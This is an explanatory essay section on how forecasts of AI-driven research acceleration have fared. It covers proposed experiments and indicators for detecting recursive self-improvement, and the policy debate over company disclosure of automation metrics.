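The best-documented test is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so the scenario was always at the fast end of what they expected.

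*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's final stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, which would put the final stage between August 2027 and the end of 2028. By August 2026, the group's range was 70–90% of the predicted pace.

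Being off by a quarter is a good result for a detailed forecast in a field that changes this fast. Some specific predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and the leading American company secures itself against major criminal hackers by mid-2026, but neither had clearly happened by then. The group's biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, as measured by one survey.

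AI's contribution to research, the measure most relevant to RSI, had lagged well behind the other measures in August. In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. The real contribution cannot have changed that much in three months. Most of the shift came from replacing the group's own estimate with METR's, so the uncertainty is at least as large as the difference between the two estimates.

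Forecasts made for 2026, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's central estimate was about 2. His forecast was consistent with his private estimate of a 1.7 times uplift to research labour, which under his own rule makes software progress 1.34 times as fast and overall progress about 1.17 times as fast. If METR is right, he underestimated how much AI was helping researchers. But METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3, so he may still be nearly right. Cotra's January forecast for time horizons was also too low, and she dropped it within two months.

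OpenAI met its target of an AI research intern on time, by its own measurements. That makes its March 2028 target somewhat more believable, since the company evidently had a realistic idea of what its models would do a year later. But this is a single success, and OpenAI defined the target and judged the result itself.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. After publishing a scenario set in 2027, Kokotajlo came to expect an automated coder only in late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April he had moved that median to mid-2028. In November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, the harder milestone, in 2027. Changing a date by a year or more within months is a proper response to evidence, but the next few months of evidence could easily move it by another year.

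## Indicators and experiments proposed to settle the question

Forecasts can shift by a year within months because they depend on a few quantities that hardly anyone has measured, such as how far extra labour can replace experiment compute. *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Developers could measure several of the unmeasured quantities, and some of the experiments would be fairly cheap.

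### Teams with older models

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that five of the researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 suggested testing for automation by measuring how much AI tools raise researchers' productivity, instead of testing agents that work alone. A developer could do this by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a month. Reviewers would then grade each team's results without knowing which model it had used. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 compared models this way on one fixed task. Running the comparison on ordinary projects would also show whether a newer model helps people choose experiments and interpret results.

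If each new model's advantage over its predecessor holds steady or grows, AI's help with research is compounding, which recursive self-improvement requires. An advantage that shrinks with each generation, or appears only in coding, would suggest a bounded speed-up. Only the developer can run this trial with unreleased models, though an outside evaluator could specify the analysis in advance. The result could arrive before the new model has helped shape its successor, which gives about one model generation of warning.

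The experiment would slow the company's research only slightly. If people work 1.8 times as fast with the newer model, as in METR's pilot, teams on the older one lose 44% of their output. With a tenth of the teams in that group, the company loses about 4% of a month's research, or roughly one working day. The experiment could understate the difference between the models, because teams on the older model can borrow code and findings from colleagues on the newer one. It could also overstate the difference if those teams had built their habits around the newer model.

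*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related trial as one of 14 metrics. The trial gives the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams on a wide range of tasks, people would be adding little, and full RSI would look much closer. If the mixed teams did better, people would still be contributing, but how would depend on what the trial's rules let them do. For example, if they mostly reviewed the AI's work, their review must have improved it.

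Outsiders can use public models to compare AI working alone with AI working alongside people. The comparison requires many kinds of task, because well-defined work suits AI alone and ambiguous work suits collaboration. Chan and colleagues also note that human participants differ from one trial to the next, so results are hard to compare over time.

### Teams with more or less compute

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate about a software intelligence explosion needs experiments. The most useful experiment might be to vary how much computing power teams get for testing ideas, but Chan and colleagues' list does not include it. A developer would need four groups of projects, one for each combination of an older or newer model with full or reduced computing power for experiments.

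The following example uses invented numbers and the two production functions from the growth models. It supposes that the newer model supplies ten times as much research labour as the older one.

| How labour and compute combine | Experiment compute | Output, older model | Output, newer model | Gain from newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | Full | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | A quarter | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 times |
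| CES with σ = 2/3 | Full | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 times |
| CES with σ = 2/3 | A quarter | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.7 times |

If the newer model's gain persists when compute is cut, better AI can make up for scarce chips, and a software intelligence explosion remains possible. If the gain shrinks, chips limit what AI labour can achieve. The developer could estimate σ from how much the gain changes.

If the output of similar projects typically differs by a factor of two, telling the two functions apart would take about 75 projects in each group. If the newer model supplied only 1.8 times the labour, it would take about 850, which is probably more than any company has. A company could instead have AI agents attempt thousands of small research tasks with different compute budgets, but that would only show how well labour replaces compute in small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case depends on experiments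 close in size to the largest training runs.

This experiment could give the most warning, perhaps several generations, because it estimates the ceiling before progress reaches it. Developers would have to repeat it, since σ could rise as AI gets better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

OpenAI came close to running such an experiment by accident in August, when it restricted its Astra model and most of the freed chips went to other models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the allocation to those other models rose about 17%. Given their 59% cut, Astra-class models must have been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI could compare how much the affected teams' output changed after the restriction with how much other teams' output changed.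 The comparison would be imperfect, because the restriction also changed what work the teams could do. It would also be weak evidence about the company's overall pace, because total compute hardly changed.

### The same research task for each new model

Giving every generation of models the same task removes differences between teams and projects from the comparison. Anthropic's training-code test does this, but it does not show whether the gains would carry over to real training. A better version would give each model the same chips and one week to improve a method for training small models, then test the resulting method on a model a hundred times larger.

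If the self-improvement loop were closing, the gains that carry over to the larger model would grow from one generation to the next. If only the gains on small models grew, AI would be getting better at tuning small programs without contributing much to its successors. Outsiders could run the small-model half of this test on released models, but only a few organisations can afford the large-model half. The test can start as soon as a model is finished, so it can provide as much as one generation of warning.

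The task has to stay difficult and secret, because a model may have seen published solutions in training. METR has been looking for measures suited to this kind of work, and in July 2026 it proposed the "expenditure horizon", which measures how well an agent optimises something. METR illustrated it with NanoGPT, a small language model.

### Indicators to follow over time

Companies have to decide deliberately to run experiments, but they could track other indicators using records they mostly already have. In the table, "warning" is a rough judgement of how many model generations before a closed loop the signal would probably appear.

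| Indicator | Who could measure it | Sign of a closing loop | Sign of a bounded speed-up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at fixed model sizes | Developers | Doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency | Doubling effort less than doubles efficiency | Up to one generation |
| Acceleration factor | Developers; outsiders for released models | It rises by more each time | It rises by less each time | Little or none |
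| Human interventions per project | Developers, from agent logs | Corrections and decisions both approach zero | Corrections fall but decisions do not | About one generation |
| AI's share of planning and idea selection | Developers and auditors | AI's choices work as well as people's | AI suggests, but people choose better | One generation or less |
| Research staff against output | Developers; outsiders roughly | Output accelerates while staff numbers fall | Output grows only as staff and chips do | Little |

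Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given score. A company that also recorded its research effort could estimate r, the returns to that effort, from its own data. If cumulative effort doubled, r would be 2 if efficiency quadrupled and about 0.6 if efficiency rose only 1.5-fold.

These measurements have to use fixed model sizes, because some methods help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. A company that scaled up by that much would record a fourfold gain in efficiency without any new ideas. The main cost of measuring efficiency properly is that it could require training extra models that the company will never use.

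### Three generations of an acceleration factor

The acceleration factor is the most direct measure of whether AI progress is speeding up further progress, but a single value is not enough to show this. In this hypothetical example, each model generation adds as much progress as used to take 12 months. Compute and software each used to contribute half of progress, and compute still grows at its usual rate.

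| Invented series | | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | Acceleration factor | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| | Months taken | 8 | 6 | 5.5 |
| | Software speed-up | 2 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Accelerating | Acceleration factor | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| | Months taken | 8 | 6 | 3.4 |
| | Software speed-up | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The series are identical until the third model, so an observer with two measurements could not tell which one the company was on.

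In the levelling series, the factor first rises by 0.5 and then by 0.2. If each further rise is also 40% of the one before, the factor settles at about 2.3. In the growth models, that corresponds to a feedback strength f of about 0.7. AI would help a great deal, and progress would stay fast as long as the numbers of staff and chips kept growing, but progress would not sustain itself without that growth.

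The accelerating series could come from an explosion or from an f below the self-sustaining level. The pace rises by 33% and then by 75%, and another 75% rise would bring the factor to about 6. An f of 0.9, which is below the self-sustaining level, would eventually produce a factor of 5.5, so the company could be heading toward that instead. Faster growth in compute could also explain the last jump. To rule that out, an evaluator would need the company's compute figures and its efficiency at fixed sizes.

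Measurement error makes the two series even harder to tell apart. If the error intervals were proportionally as wide as the one around METR's estimate of 1.9, the last value would lie between 1.7 and 3.2 in the levelling series and between 2.8 and 5.2 in the accelerating series. These ranges overlap slightly even before allowing for different assumptions about task difficulty.

The warning time also shrinks as progress accelerates, which is when it is most needed. In the accelerating series, the third model is ready after about 17 months. If the pace rose by 75% again, the fourth would follow two months later, and testing the third would take up part of that time. Evaluators can gain some time by including unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic.

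### What people still do

Human interventions should be measured per fixed amount of work, such as what a person would do in 100 hours, because agents now take on longer projects than they did a year ago. The count should also separate corrections of mistakes from decisions about direction, because an agent that never needs correcting but asks what to study next is not carrying out the whole cycle of self-improvement on its own.

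Interventions could also fall because people have stopped checking. To detect this, Chan and colleagues suggest that a company take random samples of AI-written code, analyses and training logs, and record any defects, how serious they were, who had reviewed the work and when the defects were noticed. If interventions fell, a fall in later defects would mean that AI had become more reliable, while a rise would mean that people had stopped checking.

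Chan and colleagues propose measuring AI's part in planning by attaching a short survey to each major decision, such as launching a large training run or dividing compute between teams. Respondents would record whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Epoch AI suggests sorting a company's internal AI usage by task, separating writing experiment code from deciding which experiment to run next. Either approach would show how often AI takes part, but not whether its choices are good. A company could test the quality of those choices by running both the researcher's choice and the model's on a random sample of decisions.

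Staff numbers are easy to count but a poor early signal. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needed human researchers. The share of research spending that goes on compute is also an unreliable signal, because it rises when a company plans a bigger training run. A company-wide holiday would be an easy extra test. If agents did nearly as much useful research in a week without people as in a normal week, that would be strong evidence that AI was becoming able to improve itself without human help, though less so if people had planned the week's work in advance.

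All the measures of automation share a weakness when automation is nearly complete. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do almost every task while a single human activity still limited progress, and that automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. If AI's share of the work rose from 98% to 99%, the change would hardly show on a chart, but the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would double from 50-fold to 100-fold.

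There is also no agreement on what values of these indicators should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that Anthropic publishes several measures of automation without saying what values would trigger limits. It proposes instead that development continue only while the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building. Such an audit could give early warning, because people may lose track of the research before AI can do it without them.

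### Access and reporting

Most of these measurements require data from the companies. CSET describes what companies now disclose as patchy and voluntary, and notes that the first transparency laws for frontier AI do not focus on research automation. In March 2025, METR advised the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research.

METR has also proposed a transparency framework to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. As summarised in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers would share more about how they train models and what their internal models can do, including models they never release. They could share sensitive information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that such rules could discourage developers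 from looking for risks. The same problem would affect the experiments above, since a company that must report any result it gets can avoid reporting by never running the test, so a rule would have to require companies to run the tests as well.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR generous access earlier, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Apart from exceptions that the report points out, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted much more in November, which suggests that evidence about speed is harder to publish than evidence about misbehaviour, probably because it is more useful to rivals.

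In September, OpenAI wrote that the public needs both transparency about specific risks, incidents and safeguards and an understanding of how AI drives research inside AI companies. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, with the United States taking the lead. Common definitions would help a great deal by making the companies' ratios of agent work to human work comparable.

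Two bills before the US Congress would require some reporting. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of their report for the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), describe what each covers:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce that summarise the catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models. Companies would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
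- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

As Fist and Khan describe them, neither bill would require companies to report an acceleration factor, an estimate of σ or a count of human interventions. The word "unprompted" could also exclude most of what matters. Agents at AI companies normally work on tasks people give them, so a company could double its pace with such agents and perhaps never have to file a report.

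The journalist Kelsey Piper has called for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports her. He wants Congress to see METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could produce the redacted analysis of bottlenecks within months, and Congress could keep it confidential. However, it would not provide new experimental results, and it would cover only one company's situation on one date.

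Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the discussion about auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. In her view, more people would need to see the evidence before anyone could agree on standards. Her argument concerns that risk in general, but it applies well to METR's estimate that AI explains 80% of the acceleration, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

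### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's wish not to help competitors is a good reason to withhold training methods. Publishing them could cause the acceleration that the evidence is meant to detect, which should concern anyone who fears a race. It is a weaker reason to withhold ratios, such as an acceleration factor or the change in a model's usefulness when a team has fewer chips. Rivals could not learn how to train a model from these ratios, although they could learn how well an investment in automation pays.

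Chan and colleagues rate their metrics by sensitivity. They consider the division of compute between activities highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and productivity. They consider efficiency gains much less sensitive. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would protect companies but could hide the most important event, which is one company accelerating much faster than the others. If three companies had acceleration factors of 1.2 and a fourth had 3.5, the average would be only about 1.8.

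Fist and Khan reply that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the industry-level technical figures already, and that the public interest in how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial concerns. They would still keep some recent breakthroughs confidential. They oppose a legal duty to publish this information and prefer voluntary disclosure, with mandates only for matters such as risk management and incidents. Companies would then still decide whether to publish the most important figures, and could release only the flattering ones. Fist and Khan also want the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to place staff inside the companies, which would do more than voluntary disclosure to reveal a change of pace early.

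The AI Futures Project has proposed a far more radical plan, "Plan A", under which the United States and China would agree to regulate frontier development together. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan. Everyone could see roughly anything that one AI researcher could see, and anyone could run any experiment that a company's researchers could run. Outsiders could then carry out nearly every test described here. They could also copy every advance, so this much openness makes sense only alongside the limits on development that the agreement would allow.
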